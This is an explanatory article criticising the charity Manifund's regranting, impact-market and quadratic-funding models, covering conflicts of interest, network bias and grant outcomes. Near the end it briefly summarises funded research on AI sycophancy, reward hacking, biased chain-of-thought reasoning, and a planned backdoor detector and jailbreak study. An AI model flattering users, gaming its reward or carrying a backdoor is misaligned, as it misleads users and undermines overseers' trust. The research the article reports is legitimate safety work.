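# Criticisms of Manifund's regranting and impact market models

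## What is Manifund, and how does it give out money?

Manifund is a small US charity that funds projects in AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) and, with much smaller sums, in biosecurity, forecasting, animal welfare and other causes. Unlike a typical foundation, where staff read applications and a committee decides on them, Manifund mostly does without a committee. In its main programme, called regranting, a donor delegates a grant budget to individuals, the regrantors, who each decide alone what to fund. Manifund has also run markets in which investors buy shares in charitable projects, and a round in which members of the public directed the money. Its donors, grantees and critics come largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good.

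### Origins

Manifund's legal entity is older than its website. It began in 2022 as Manifold for Charity, a nonprofit that the company Manifold set up so that traders on its prediction markets could turn their winnings into donations. On these markets, people bet on future events in a play currency called mana. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt later that year, gave the nonprofit $500,000. Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifold and Manifund, recalls in *What happened to impact markets?* (2026) that the nonprofit was only a side project at the time.

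Manifund itself grew out of a request from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had already run one round of its grant programme, ACX Grants. He wanted to pay for projects through an impact market (explained below) and suggested a low-stakes trial with small forecasting projects. In early 2023, Chen and the programmer Rachel Weinberg built the first version of the site in under two weeks.

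Once investors had put their money in, the two had little to do for six months while the projects ran. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, then asked whether Manifund would organise regranting, which the Future Fund had pioneered. He put Chen in touch with a donor, whom Manifund identifies only as "D", and who offered $1.5 million. Manifund launched the programme in July 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million. The Future Fund had given out roughly $100 million in the six months its own version ran. At the time of the launch, Manifund still described itself as the charitable arm of Manifold Markets.

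### How a regrant works

A donor gives money to Manifund, a nonprofit, and either divides it among regrantors or lets Manifund decide how to divide it. Each regrantor then looks for something to fund, usually starting by talking with a potential recipient, who may be an old colleague, a stranger who applied through the site, or someone who had not thought of asking for money. After choosing a grant, the regrantor writes a public explanation of it. Manifund's staff check and approve the grant, then credit the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money.

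Staff check whether the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission. Manifund's published rules allow regrants to registered charities and individuals, and to companies after some vetting, but not to political campaigns. Manifund may veto a grant for any reason but promises to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". In practice, then, one person decides whether a legal, on-mission grant is a good idea. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund examines those more closely.

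By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports much of the same work, has its members score each proposal and funds those whose average score is high enough. A commenter who had served there described this method under the launch announcement and admitted that it was overkill for many small grants. Chen replied that he would lean towards moving faster on grants below about $20,000.

Speed was a large part of the appeal in 2023, because the collapse of FTX had left other EA funders slow to respond. Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By the 2025 round, it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation when necessary. In an early example of the sort of grant the founders had in mind, Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who works on biosecurity, gave $41,700 to a team preparing a proposal to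 the UK government on detecting pathogens and disinfecting air. The team had an October deadline, and Kleinwaks could cover the whole cost from a $50,000 budget without consulting another funder.

Manifund publishes who gave each regrant, who received it, the amount, the purpose, and the regrantor's reasons. It sends applicants who need privacy to other funders. The founders argued that openness would let outsiders criticise decisions and give each regrantor a track record that donors could inspect before giving more money.

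Much therefore depends on who gets a budget. Chen explained in the discussion of the launch that in 2023 the anonymous donor had nominated the regrantors with up to $400,000, while Manifund's own team had picked those with about $50,000. In its review of the year, Manifund counted five large regrantors, funded by the donor's gift, and eleven small ones, funded mainly by a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund used the small budgets to bet on people with little or no grantmaking record. Chen and Weinberg, by then married, took two of these budgets, mainly to test the site by using it, and commenters objected.

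By 2025 Manifund had shifted towards more established regrantors, with budgets of $100,000 or more. The first ten in that year's round included researchers and managers from Google DeepMind, the AI-testing organisations Apollo and METR, and the grantmaker Longview. Manifund said it looked for people with good taste in people and projects, at least five hours a month for the work, contacts in places or subjects that other funders miss, and no easy access to other grant money, though it made exceptions to the last criterion.

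### The open call

Alongside regranting, Manifund runs an open call, a listing where anyone can post a project for regrantors and the public to fund. It resembles the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, except that backers receive nothing in return. The founders started it to give regrantors more projects to consider. Chen spent half of his budget on projects that arrived this way, but other regrantors generally preferred projects they had initiated.

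In 2023 people posted 150 projects, and about 40 individual donors gave a total of $95,000. The largest donor gave $25,000, and the founders had not previously known most of the donors. Screening every application was steady work for the staff of one full-time and one half-time person, and many of the applications seemed to them unlikely to do much good.

### Impact certificates

An impact certificate is a share in a charitable project. The project's founders post a plan and the minimum funding they need, and investors buy shares. If the project goes well, a retroactive funder, a donor who pays for good work after it is done, may buy those shares from whoever holds them. An impact market is the buying and selling of shares in the hope of that payment. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had proposed versions of the idea years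 before Manifund tried it.

The attraction is that investors, rather than the retroactive funder, have to predict which projects will work, and they lose their own money when they are wrong. Alexander argues that the funder need only recognise which projects worked, which is far easier than predicting it.

*Impact certificates*, the guide on Manifund's website, gives an example in which a research team asks for $5,000 to build a forecasting model for pandemics. An investor pays $3,000 for half the shares in the project, which values the whole project at $6,000. Other investors put in the remaining $2,000 at the same price and get a third of the shares, leaving a sixth. Three months later, the model has proved useful to hospitals, and a foundation offers to buy every share at a valuation of $18,000. The first investor's half now sells for $9,000, a profit of $6,000.

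For legal reasons, Manifund lets investors use that profit only for donations to charity, so an investor who guesses well has more money to give away.

If the foundation had valued the project at $6,000, the investor would have just recovered their $3,000, and if no funder had turned up, they would have got nothing back. If the investor expected either an $18,000 valuation or no buyer at all, the purchase would break even on average only if the chance of the $18,000 valuation were one in three. An investor has to guess both whether the project will work and whether anybody will pay for it afterwards.

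An auction sets the opening price. Each bidder names a sum and a valuation, and Manifund takes the bids in order from the highest valuation down until the shares run out. All successful bidders then pay the price in the lowest successful bid. Say that the pandemic team receives these offers:

| Sum offered | Valuation |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 |
| $3,000 | $8,000 |
| $2,000 | $6,000 |
| $3,000 | $5,000 |

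The first three bids total $6,000, which buys the whole project at a $6,000 valuation, so those three succeed at that price and the fourth bidder gets nothing. If there had been only two bids of $2,000 each, the total would have fallen short of the $5,000 minimum and the project would not have gone ahead.

At first, Manifund admitted only accredited investors, a US legal category for people above certain levels of income or wealth. For the ACX Grants round that opened in December 2023, it used the model of a donor-advised fund so that anyone could invest. The holder of such a fund has already given the money to charity and only advises on where it goes next.

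### Quadratic funding

In August 2024 Manifund announced EA Community Choice, a $200,000 round for projects that serve the effective altruism community, funded by an anonymous donor. Half the money was for participants to give away. Anyone who filled in a short form could claim $100 to direct, plus $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, so allowances ranged from $100 to $800. These signs included pledging a tenth of one's income, organising a local group, working full-time at an EA organisation and having a Manifund account before August. People could give to projects they worked on if they mentioned the connection in a comment.

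The other $100,000 was a matching pool, which Manifund divided by quadratic funding, a rule that favours projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. Before scaling to the size of the pool, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)²

Suppose two projects have each raised $100. The first received ten gifts of $10. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, the ten square roots add up to about 31.6, and 31.6 squared is about 1,000, so the project's total is $1,000. The second received one gift of $100. The square root of 100 is 10, and 10 squared is 100, so its total is $100. In general, when n donors give equal amounts, the rule multiplies their combined gifts by n.

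The pool was limited, so projects could not simply collect these totals. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* states that each project's match is proportional to its total. If the two projects above were the only ones in the round, the first would receive about $91,000 of the pool and the second about $9,000.

Manifund ran the experiment because it thought a handful of grantmakers made most of the movement's funding decisions and probably missed what people on the ground knew. It suggested, but did not require, that participants give according to how much value they had already got from a project.

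### How much money is involved

Manifund gives out most of its money through regranting. In 2023 it sent $2.06 million to 88 projects. Of these, 54 received grants totalling $2.01 million, and the other 34 raised a combined $45,000, around 2 per cent of the total, through impact certificates. Technical AI safety research received $1.57 million.

Manifund reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 round. Its most recent figures come from *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of regrants up to June 2026. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants. The grants averaged a little under $14,000, but the five best-funded projects together received over two-fifths of the money. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors.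 Since 2023 the programme has given out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects.

Manifund set its 2026 fundraising target at $2 million to $5 million. With $2 million, it would fund 10 to 15 regrantors, starting with $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a proven record and $50,000 each to 20 others. Manifund asks donors to add 5 per cent for its own running costs. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, which Manifund published later, lists people it hoped to recruit, but the budgets on offer still depended on raising the first $2 million.

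Manifund has also begun to invite regrantors who bring their own money. According to its *Why self fund your regranting*, a person with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can choose the grants while Manifund handles grant agreements and payments. Several past regrantors work at AI companies and may now be rich enough to do this, which would move Manifund away from its original model, in which donors supplied the money and regrantors supplied the knowledge.

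Critics have found fault with each of these routes. They say that regrantors fund people they already know, and that personal ties influenced who became a regrantor. Some doubt that one person deciding within days can judge a grant as well as a committee with more time. Others argue that impact markets attract too few investors to identify the good projects, or that letting the public choose rewards popularity.

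## Do personal ties and conflicts of interest decide who gets funded?

The complaint that Manifund favours its friends dates from the launch of its regranting programme. An anonymous commenter on the July 2023 launch announcement asked whether Manifund was just choosing regrantors from people its founders knew and liked. The commenter also objected that co-founder Rachel Weinberg, who was Austin Chen's partner, had a $50,000 budget to give away.

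Chen replied in the thread under Manifund's announcement that he had consulted Scott Alexander and the charity's board of advisers before hiring Weinberg earlier that year to build the site. Weinberg's six-week contract later became a full-time job. Chen also said the budgets let both founders use their own product and learn what regrantors needed from it. The consultation he described was about the job, and he did not say that the board had considered the budget, although one commenter thanked him as if it had.

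Other commenters agreed that the site needed testing but questioned the amount. One suggested $50, or play money in a test account. Another, who had made grants, thought nobody would learn to make consequential decisions with $50 but had some sympathy for $5,000 or $10,000. A third pointed out that $10,000 would fund the same number of grants at a fifth of the size, and that a well-built site was no reason to give its builder $50,000. Chen disagreed, saying that $10,000 covers a month or two of one person's salary and so amounts to a single grant. He invited critics to judge the grants themselves.

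Weinberg conceded more than Chen did. She agreed that the arrangement looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she did not want the budget. She still thought it had been a good decision, because making grants had led her to change the questions regrantors answer in their write-ups and how the site displays projects short of money. She also argued that the $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account. That may have been true in July, but later in 2023 Manifund had a waiting list of promising regrantors it could not afford to fund, so someone else could have used the money within months. Her argument that making grants let her test the site is better, though it supports giving her some budget, not $50,000 in particular.

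A separate objection was that the founders had appointed themselves as grantmakers. They replied that staff make the grants by default at every EA grantmaker. The commenter who raised the objection saw no problem if the donors also thought of the founders as grantmakers, and the founders answered that they had told their main donor in advance. But that donor's gift paid for the large budgets, not the $50,000 ones. Most of the money for the smaller budgets came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and neither founder mentioned asking it.

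Weinberg made no regrants in the 2025 round. Chen made 30, worth about $92,000 of the $2.0 million on Manifund's dashboard. Testing the product is a weak explanation for a budget in its third year, and Chen is now a regrantor who also runs the programme. In June 2025, he announced in a single comment that he was approving a project called AI Digest and giving it $10,000 himself.

### Regrantors and the people they know

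Two of the grants Manifund singled out for praise in its review of 2023 went to people their regrantors had mentored. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Jesse Hoogland's team to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Adam Gleave gave $10,500 to a researcher he still worked with for introductory material on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Hoogland's project.

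Manifund agrees with its critics that regrantors fund people they know, but regards such ties as the point of the programme. Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, called Hubinger's grant "the sweet spot for regranting" in his review *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025). A donor can learn from public information that Hubinger is a good researcher, but needs Hubinger to identify which of his former students are. In its 2025 guidance, Manifund went further and asked for "local" grants, made within a regrantor's own network and unknown to the big funders.

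Whether that is a fault depends on what the tie provides. A mentor may overrate a student, and shares some of the credit if the student does well, though none of the money. But a mentor has also watched the student work for months, and has learned more than an application form can convey. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made this defence on Manifund in May 2026, when he gave about $19,000 to two researchers for work on a paper he had supervised. He called the conflict of interest obvious, but said that he did not profit financially and that he set a higher bar for mentoring people than for funding them. That is probably true, but it means the real decision comes earlier, when Nanda chooses whom to mentor. Anyone he turns down as a student also loses this route to a grant, and outsiders cannot inspect that choice.

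A second opinion would help, and Richardson counts support from several regrantors as further evidence for a project. Hoogland's team eventually received $143,200 from four regrantors. According to Manifund, Weinberg and Ryan Kidd contributed because of Hubinger's endorsement. Kidd also co-directs MATS, the training programme in which Hubinger had mentored Hoogland. The four regrantors therefore did not judge the project independently, although the team did well afterwards.

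### When the employer benefits

MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and many of its alumni go on to work at AI companies. In 2023 it raised $190,000 through Manifund, including $150,000 from the regrantor Tristan Hume, who worked at Anthropic. The only other regrantor to contribute, Hubinger, also worked there. Weinberg remarked in the 2023 review that the two seemed willing to pay for the talent MATS brought to "their company and field". When Hume explained his funding on Manifund, he mentioned MATS research that had informed the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team.

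As far as the public record shows, neither man gained personally, and MATS trains people for the whole field. But their employer, Anthropic, was among the beneficiaries, and a donor might reasonably ask why charity should pay for part of its recruitment. Manifund later rated the grant lower for a different reason. In 2025 it described Hubinger's gift to MATS as less exciting than gifts to the people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less well known.

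Hume's example of a successful MATS researcher was Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI-testing organisation Apollo. Apollo received $335,000 from Hume, Hubinger and a third regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, and in 2025 Hobbhahn became a regrantor. Two others among the first ten regrantors that year, Tamay Besiroglu and Lisa Thiergart, also came from organisations that Manifund had funded. Manifund presents this as a benefit, since grants introduce it to good people. It also means that people whose work the network has already backed choose who gets funded next.

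Dan Hendrycks went beyond funding acquaintances by giving $250,000 to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. The project was a publication now called AI Frontiers, and he became its editor-in-chief. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. A donor who admires the Center can give to it directly, while a donor who wants Hendrycks to find good work elsewhere gets nothing from such a grant.

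Hendrycks disputed his inclusion among the poor fits. He said AI Frontiers was only weeks old, and that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, would be a fairer example because it was similar and had a longer record. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists that $190,000 grant among the programme's successes. It describes the recipients as a PhD student and an undergraduate and mentions no tie to Hendrycks. But the benchmark's success does not answer Richardson's objection that donors gave money for a regrantor to find projects, and he acted as a fundraiser instead.

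### Money and favours

The cases so far involve knowledge, loyalty and institutional interest. Three others involve something closer to private benefit.

Manifund's weakest disclosure concerns one of its largest transactions with an insider, a $300,000 loan in 2023 to AltX, a trading firm belonging to Abramovitch. Manifund had raised his regranting budget by $50,000 that summer in recognition of his grants, according to its post *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. It explained that it felt aligned with the borrower and found the pitch compelling, and it reported a "nice return". That return shows that the charity did not lose money on the loan, but not whether Abramovitch got a favour. Judging that would require the interest rate, the security he offered and the name of whoever approved the terms, and Manifund's review of the year gives none of these.

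The sums were smaller at Lantern Bioworks, a company developing an engineered bacterium to prevent tooth decay. Manifund invested $40,000 from the budgets of Chen and another regrantor, under a contract that entitles the investor to shares later. The company afterwards gave the bacterium to people including Manifund's staff, which the 2023 review noted as a conflict of interest. Lantern had applied through the open call, so this conflict did not start with a grant to a friend. The benefit was modest and came after the decision, but it would matter more if Manifund had to decide whether to invest again.

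The third case comes from the forecasting mini-grants round, Manifund's first impact market. One project, Manifolio, was a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold, the prediction market that Chen co-founded. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that Chen was an investor in the project, one of its judges, a final donor to it and a major beneficiary. Alexander decided not to worry, partly because the round was a test but mostly because Chen was still giving away more than he got across all his roles.

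The figures in Alexander's post make the case a little more awkward than that. Five judges valued each project, and the organisers planned to pay the median, which limits the influence of any one judge. At the median prices, only one of the 18 projects made its investors a profit, and it was not Manifolio. Alexander and Chen then chose to pay more for two projects they especially liked. That put three projects in profit, including Manifolio, whose six outside investors turned $4,000 into $6,900. So Manifolio must have been one of the two, and Chen helped make the decision that turned his own loss into a gain. His share of the $2,900 was small, and Alexander is probably right that Chen did not enrich himself. But the investors in the other 15 projects had no fellow investor who was both an organiser and a judge and could argue for a higher price, unless Chen had also invested in those projects.

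### Does a Bay Area network find only Bay Area projects?

Even with no conflict of interest, a programme that runs on personal networks will miss people outside them. A commenter on the launch announcement argued that this undermines the main case for regranting, that many individuals can explore more widely than one committee. If the regrantors all know the same people, they explore the same ground. The commenter had noticed no regrantors from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia. They also asked for more women, more people from the humanities and perhaps a sceptic of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority.

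Manifund's staff largely agreed, calling the first cohort extremely centred on the US and the Bay Area. They regretted having so few people even from the UK, and put this down to their own location in San Francisco. Another commenter defended them, saying that anyone starting a project recruits from people they know and that a blind application process has drawbacks of its own. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. He meant this as a defence, but it also suggests that choosing regrantors from more places would not change much unless their contacts were more varied too.

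Manifund has since made some effort to reach people outside the Bay Area. Its 2025 criteria for choosing regrantors include geographic coverage, with Washington, London and China as examples. In 2023 Joel Becker and Renan Araujo, two regrantors who joined after the launch, set up a scholarship for people who were Chinese nationals or had lived in China. They invited nine people, all recommended by one trusted source. Grants in the 2025 round reached a research group in Sydney, a conference in New Zealand and an organisation in Germany. The dashboard does not record where grantees live, so readers cannot use it to calculate what share still goes to the Bay Area.

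The best evidence against the criticism is Becker's account of his own grants. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage as a regrantor, but he found that only one of his eight grants from 2023 had come from asking that network for recommendations, and one more from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that a $50,000 budget was too small to draw out the best ideas, and that people do not think of new projects to recommend unless someone prompts them in conversation.

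Eight grants by one regrantor are too few to settle the question, and Becker guessed that regrantors had found most of the projects they funded outside Manifund's site. His largest recent grant, $150,000 to the Sydney group, rested on an assessment he called "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". The programme can evidently fund distant groups, though it often finds them through someone's friends. Becker's early experience also slightly weakens the argument for regranting, because if a regrantor's network supplies few leads, donors are relying mainly on the regrantor's judgement.

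### Disclosure and recusal

Becker is also the clearest example of a regrantor leaving a funding decision to someone else. He came across the UK biosecurity proposal that Gavriel Kleinwaks funded, but he had a conflict of interest with the recipient and gave nothing himself. He recommended it to Kleinwaks, who talked to the team and published her own reasons for funding it. Becker's recommendation still influenced where the money went, but Kleinwaks, who did not share his conflict, made the decision.

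When Kidd supported a study of the impact of AI safety organisations, he used the milder remedy of disclosing his interests. He listed his posts at MATS and elsewhere on Manifund, and added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of the projects he funded. He paid for only part of the study, to leave room for other donors, and asked its author to publish the key results.

Both men appear to have done this by choice. Regrantors' write-ups on Manifund have a heading for conflicts of interest, but neither that heading nor Manifund's *Grant Agreement* obliges a regrantor to stand aside. One regrantor, for example, wrote "None" under the heading. The agreement, in a version signed in March 2026, binds the recipient, who may not use a grant to cause "private inurement or improper private benefit", which broadly means diverting charitable money to insiders or other private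 interests. It has no clause on ties between recipient and regrantor. In their own review, staff also check that each grant benefits the public, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*.

Other funders in the field are not especially strict either. The Long Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback* sets out a draft policy under which few conflicts would block a grant, but a fund member would withdraw if they were in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had been within the past year. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* allows grants to people the investigator knows, on the grounds that a ban would rule out some of the best opportunities. The investigator must disclose the relationship internally, and the people who approve grants consider it before deciding. Manifund discloses more to the public, which lets outsiders catch problems that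 an internal note would hide, but the person who discloses a conflict there usually also decides whether to fund the project.

The mentoring grants easily meet these rules. Hendrycks's grants are harder to assess, because an independent reviewer would have to consider whether he was the right person to judge them. When Weinberg approved the WMDP grant, she noted only that such research fell within Manifund's scope, in a comment on Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*. She cut the sum from $280,000 to $190,000 because the regranting money had run out.

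Rules that cover only grants would miss the two cases that most need a rule, Weinberg's budget and the AltX loan. Weinberg's budget was an appointment, and if Manifund had applied the Long Term Future Fund's standard to appointments, Chen would have left the decision to the board. The AltX loan was a transaction by Manifund itself, so the board was again the natural body to review it. In 2023 the board had three members, one of them Chen, and the other two had joined when the charity only passed on prediction-market winnings. Manifund said at the time that it wanted a stronger board. A rule that nobody may approve a grant, loan or budget in which they or their partner have a stake would cover these cases, as well as Chen's approval of AI Digest, and would hardly slow ordinary regrants.

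### Regrantors who spend their own money

In 2026, Manifund asked regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, and it also invited people to regrant entirely with their own money. It said many of its best regrantors had been AI company employees with good taste but, until then, little available cash.

This removes one kind of conflict. If Hubinger gives his own money to a former student, no other donor is relying on him to look further afield. Richardson's objection to the AI Frontiers grant would no longer apply either. The ban on private benefit still matters, because the money belongs to a charity once the regrantor has donated it. Manifund also encourages loans to companies and investments in them, some far larger than the Lantern deal. Jueyan Zhang of the fund AISTOF, for example, has arranged investments of $400,000 and $350,000 in two firms. Manifund's general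 policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account on the site, so a successful investor gains more money to give away but can't spend it personally.

Ties to employers become more troublesome when regrantors spend their own money. Apollo tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and two Anthropic employees were among its early backers on Manifund. They were spending other people's money, so a donor who disliked the connection could have moved the budget to someone outside the companies. Nobody can do that when employees spend their own money, and those employees may also own shares in the company whose models the grantee is supposed to examine. Manifund relies on public track records to hold regrantors to account. A regrantor with a poor record can lose a donor's support, but regrantors who use their own money don't need that support. Where a budget mixes an employee's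 money with a donor's, the donor still has reason to ask about every tie.

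## Are fast grants by single regrantors good grants?

A regrantor with no tie to a recipient can still misjudge the project, and nobody else at Manifund is responsible for catching the mistake. Regrantors do this work alongside full-time jobs, and in 2023 they were unpaid, whereas the FTX Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

### One judge or several

The fullest alternative came from Ozzie Gooen, the former Long-Term Future Fund member who had described the fund's scoring system under Manifund's launch announcement. He liked averaging votes and thought he made better grants in a team. He also wanted a full-time investigator to gather information on applicants for all the regrantors, keep a list of experts to consult, and follow up with grantees. He thought much of the value came from funding relationships that last three to ten years or more.

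Chen preferred speed for grants below about $20,000 but agreed that voting made sense for bigger ones, and suggested $100,000 as a possible threshold. He was open to hiring an investigator but wondered what the regrantor would then do besides scouting.

The argument for speed applies to most of Manifund's grants but less than half of its money. In the 2025 round, 125 of the 146 grants on Manifund's dashboard were for about $20,000 or less, and the other 21 made up roughly three-fifths of the spending. Four of those 21 were for $100,000 or more, the size at which Chen thought a vote would make sense. Manifund still lets one regrantor make grants of that size alone.

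When Manifund announced that round, it argued that people who decide alone feel responsible for the result and back more speculative projects than a committee would. This is plausible, because a project that one expert loves and four find only interesting may have too low an average score for a committee to fund. But one enthusiast can also fund a bad project this way.

Part-time work can also be careful. Joel Becker estimated that his eight grants in 2023 required about 59 hours of work, or more than an hour for every $1,000 he gave away.

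### Idle budgets and late money

Gooen had also warned that regrantors might not spend their budgets, and in 2023 that nearly happened. The five regrantors with large budgets initiated five grants from a pool of $1.4 million, while the eleven with small budgets initiated eleven from $400,000. Manifund explained that the donor had picked well-credentialed, very busy people, and that $400,000 was too little for them to set aside much time. Evan Hubinger, the exception, made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget. The donor was still fairly pleased, and judged in September that the grants were somewhat better than expected.

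Until the last couple of weeks of the year, much of the large regrantors' money looked likely to go unspent. Then Dan Hendrycks, Hubinger and Adam Gleave submitted a rush of recommendations that exceeded the remaining budget. Manifund refused two grants that it would have approved at any other time, and apologised to the people who had expected the money. It also admitted that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared in December. Quick payment does little to help a project that has already waited months for a regrantor to consider it.

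The rush did not recur in the 2025 round, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Regrantors gave about $400,000 in the last three months of 2025, a fifth of the total, and about $260,000 in the final three months of the round. Activity remained uneven among regrantors. Ryan Kidd, Chen and Neel Nanda made 90 of the 146 grants. Three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for the round, Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, do not appear on the dashboard. The others spent nearly the whole budget, so little money was left idle, but any donor who gave because of those three had their money allocated by other regrantors.

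Follow-up has also been weak. Manifund found in 2023 that grantees and grantmakers had little contact after a grant was made, although one grantee, Joseph Bloom, sent his regrantor monthly updates. Timaeus, the research organisation that Jesse Hoogland's team became, later made a second appeal on Manifund, asking for $670,000 for four projects and receiving $80,680. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* appeared more than a year after the funded work had stopped. Two of the projects had contributed to published papers, but the team had not built the planned backdoor detector or studied jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). That is a respectable result for about an eighth of the money requested, but the report came too late to help a regrantor decide whether to give more.

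### The exchange with ete

The LessWrong user ete, also known as plex, raised several of these complaints in a review of AI safety funders, and Chen replied. The exchange is probably from the second half of 2025, since ete described a mid-2023 grant as two years old.

ete's first complaint was that applicants could not tell how hard it was to get funded. At other funds, somebody with the power to say yes evaluates each application. On Manifund, ete thought, there was a good chance that nobody with a budget would. Chen answered that Manifund's bar for significant funding was about as high as other funders', and that theirs looked lower only because they hide the applications they turn down.

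ete looked through the open listings and estimated that about two-thirds had no funding and many others were only partly funded. This was better than ete had expected, and ete softened the review. The estimate is too rough to be strong evidence, because it left out closed applications and included new ones that might still find a donor. The worry about unread applications is more serious, because most regrantors prefer projects they have found themselves. ete suggested publishing success rates on the application form and having a language model pick out suitable applications for each regrantor, both of which would take little effort.

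Chen accepted that regrantors were less active than he would like and said that many grants had historically gone out late in the year. ete pointed out that this meant applicants' chances jumped at a time they had no way of knowing about.

ete and Chen disagreed most about the choice of regrantors. ete objected to Leopold Aschenbrenner and to Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize aims to automate work across the economy. Chen said that Manifund was less pessimistic about AI, and less keen on pausing it, than some LessWrong users. He asked ete to judge regrantors by their grants rather than their "vibe". Besiroglu had not made a grant yet, and Chen thought "the one grant Leopold made" was pretty good.

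That is a fair test, but Chen left out some of the evidence. Aschenbrenner had also given $200,000 to the forecasting group Epoch AI, and Manifund had already described that grant in its own review as a poor fit for the programme. The test is also no use for deciding whom to appoint, and it never produced a result in Besiroglu's case.

### What came of the $400,000 grant

ete wanted to see a retrospective on Aschenbrenner's largest grant, $400,000 for computing costs on projects supervised by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. According to Manifund's *4 different projects*, Perez had told Aschenbrenner a few days earlier that a lack of computing power was holding up the work. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000, relying heavily on his trust in Perez, and another $200,000 in October 2023 after hearing what the first half had achieved. The last update on the listing dates from then.

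The first planned project was about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it partly to human raters, who sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood to a correction.

The second project tested debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions about short stories that the judge had not read. With AI models as judges, debate closed about 60 per cent of the accuracy gap between a judge without the story and a judge with it. The debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine, and the researchers doubted that debate would work without such evidence.

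The third project aimed to make a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately how it reaches an answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained a model to resist one kind of bias and found that the model also resisted eight others. The training did not make the model's reasoning more consistent across different wordings of a question.

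The fourth project was about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend. Perez's list of posts includes one on this from May 2024, with no funder named. The grant also supported a study outside the original plan, on using models trained on images and text to supply the reward signal in training.

It is less clear how much of this Manifund paid for. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), the unplanned study, acknowledges Manifund by name. The papers on debate and biased reasoning acknowledge FAR AI, which administered the grant but also had other funding. The sycophancy paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy and OpenAI for computing resources, although Perez told Aschenbrenner the grant had helped finish it. Open Philanthropy also recommended a separate $425,800 for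 salaries and equipment so that Perez could hire four engineers.

Chen was right that the grant was pretty good, at least judging by the research. Perez did most of what he said he would, and Aschenbrenner held back half the money until he had seen results. But ete was also right that Perez was already well funded. Without a breakdown of who paid for what, outsiders can't tell whether $400,000 would have done more elsewhere.

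### The 53-fold return

By 2026 Manifund's main evidence for the programme was a different grant, the $143,200 that four regrantors gave Hoogland's team in 2023. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Manifund, in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), worked out what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup:

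20% × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

53 × $143,200 ≈ $7.6 million

The 20 per cent is the share of Resolution's grant that Manifund credits to Timaeus. Manifund considers this conservative because about half of the founding team came from there. The $599,700 is everything Timaeus raised in 2023, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The result exceeds the $5.2 million Manifund has regranted in total, so Manifund argues that this one grant more than pays for the programme.

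For this calculation, Manifund explicitly assumes that all donations in a year form a single funding round and that each year's donors buy the same fraction of the organisation. If that fraction is a tenth, the 2023 donations imply a valuation of about $6 million for Timaeus, and the $32 million for 2026 implies a valuation of $320 million, which is again 53 times as much. The ratio is the same for any fraction, so Manifund does not have to choose one.

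In an actual startup the fraction would matter, because each new round normally issues new shares and dilutes the old ones. If investors bought a tenth of Timaeus in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the holders from 2023 would keep 73 per cent of their original stake, and Manifund's $7.6 million stake would shrink to about $5.6 million. If investors bought a fifth each time, it would shrink to $3.9 million, less than Manifund has regranted. Even without dilution, the stake is worth less than $5.2 million if Timaeus is given less than 14 per cent of the credit.

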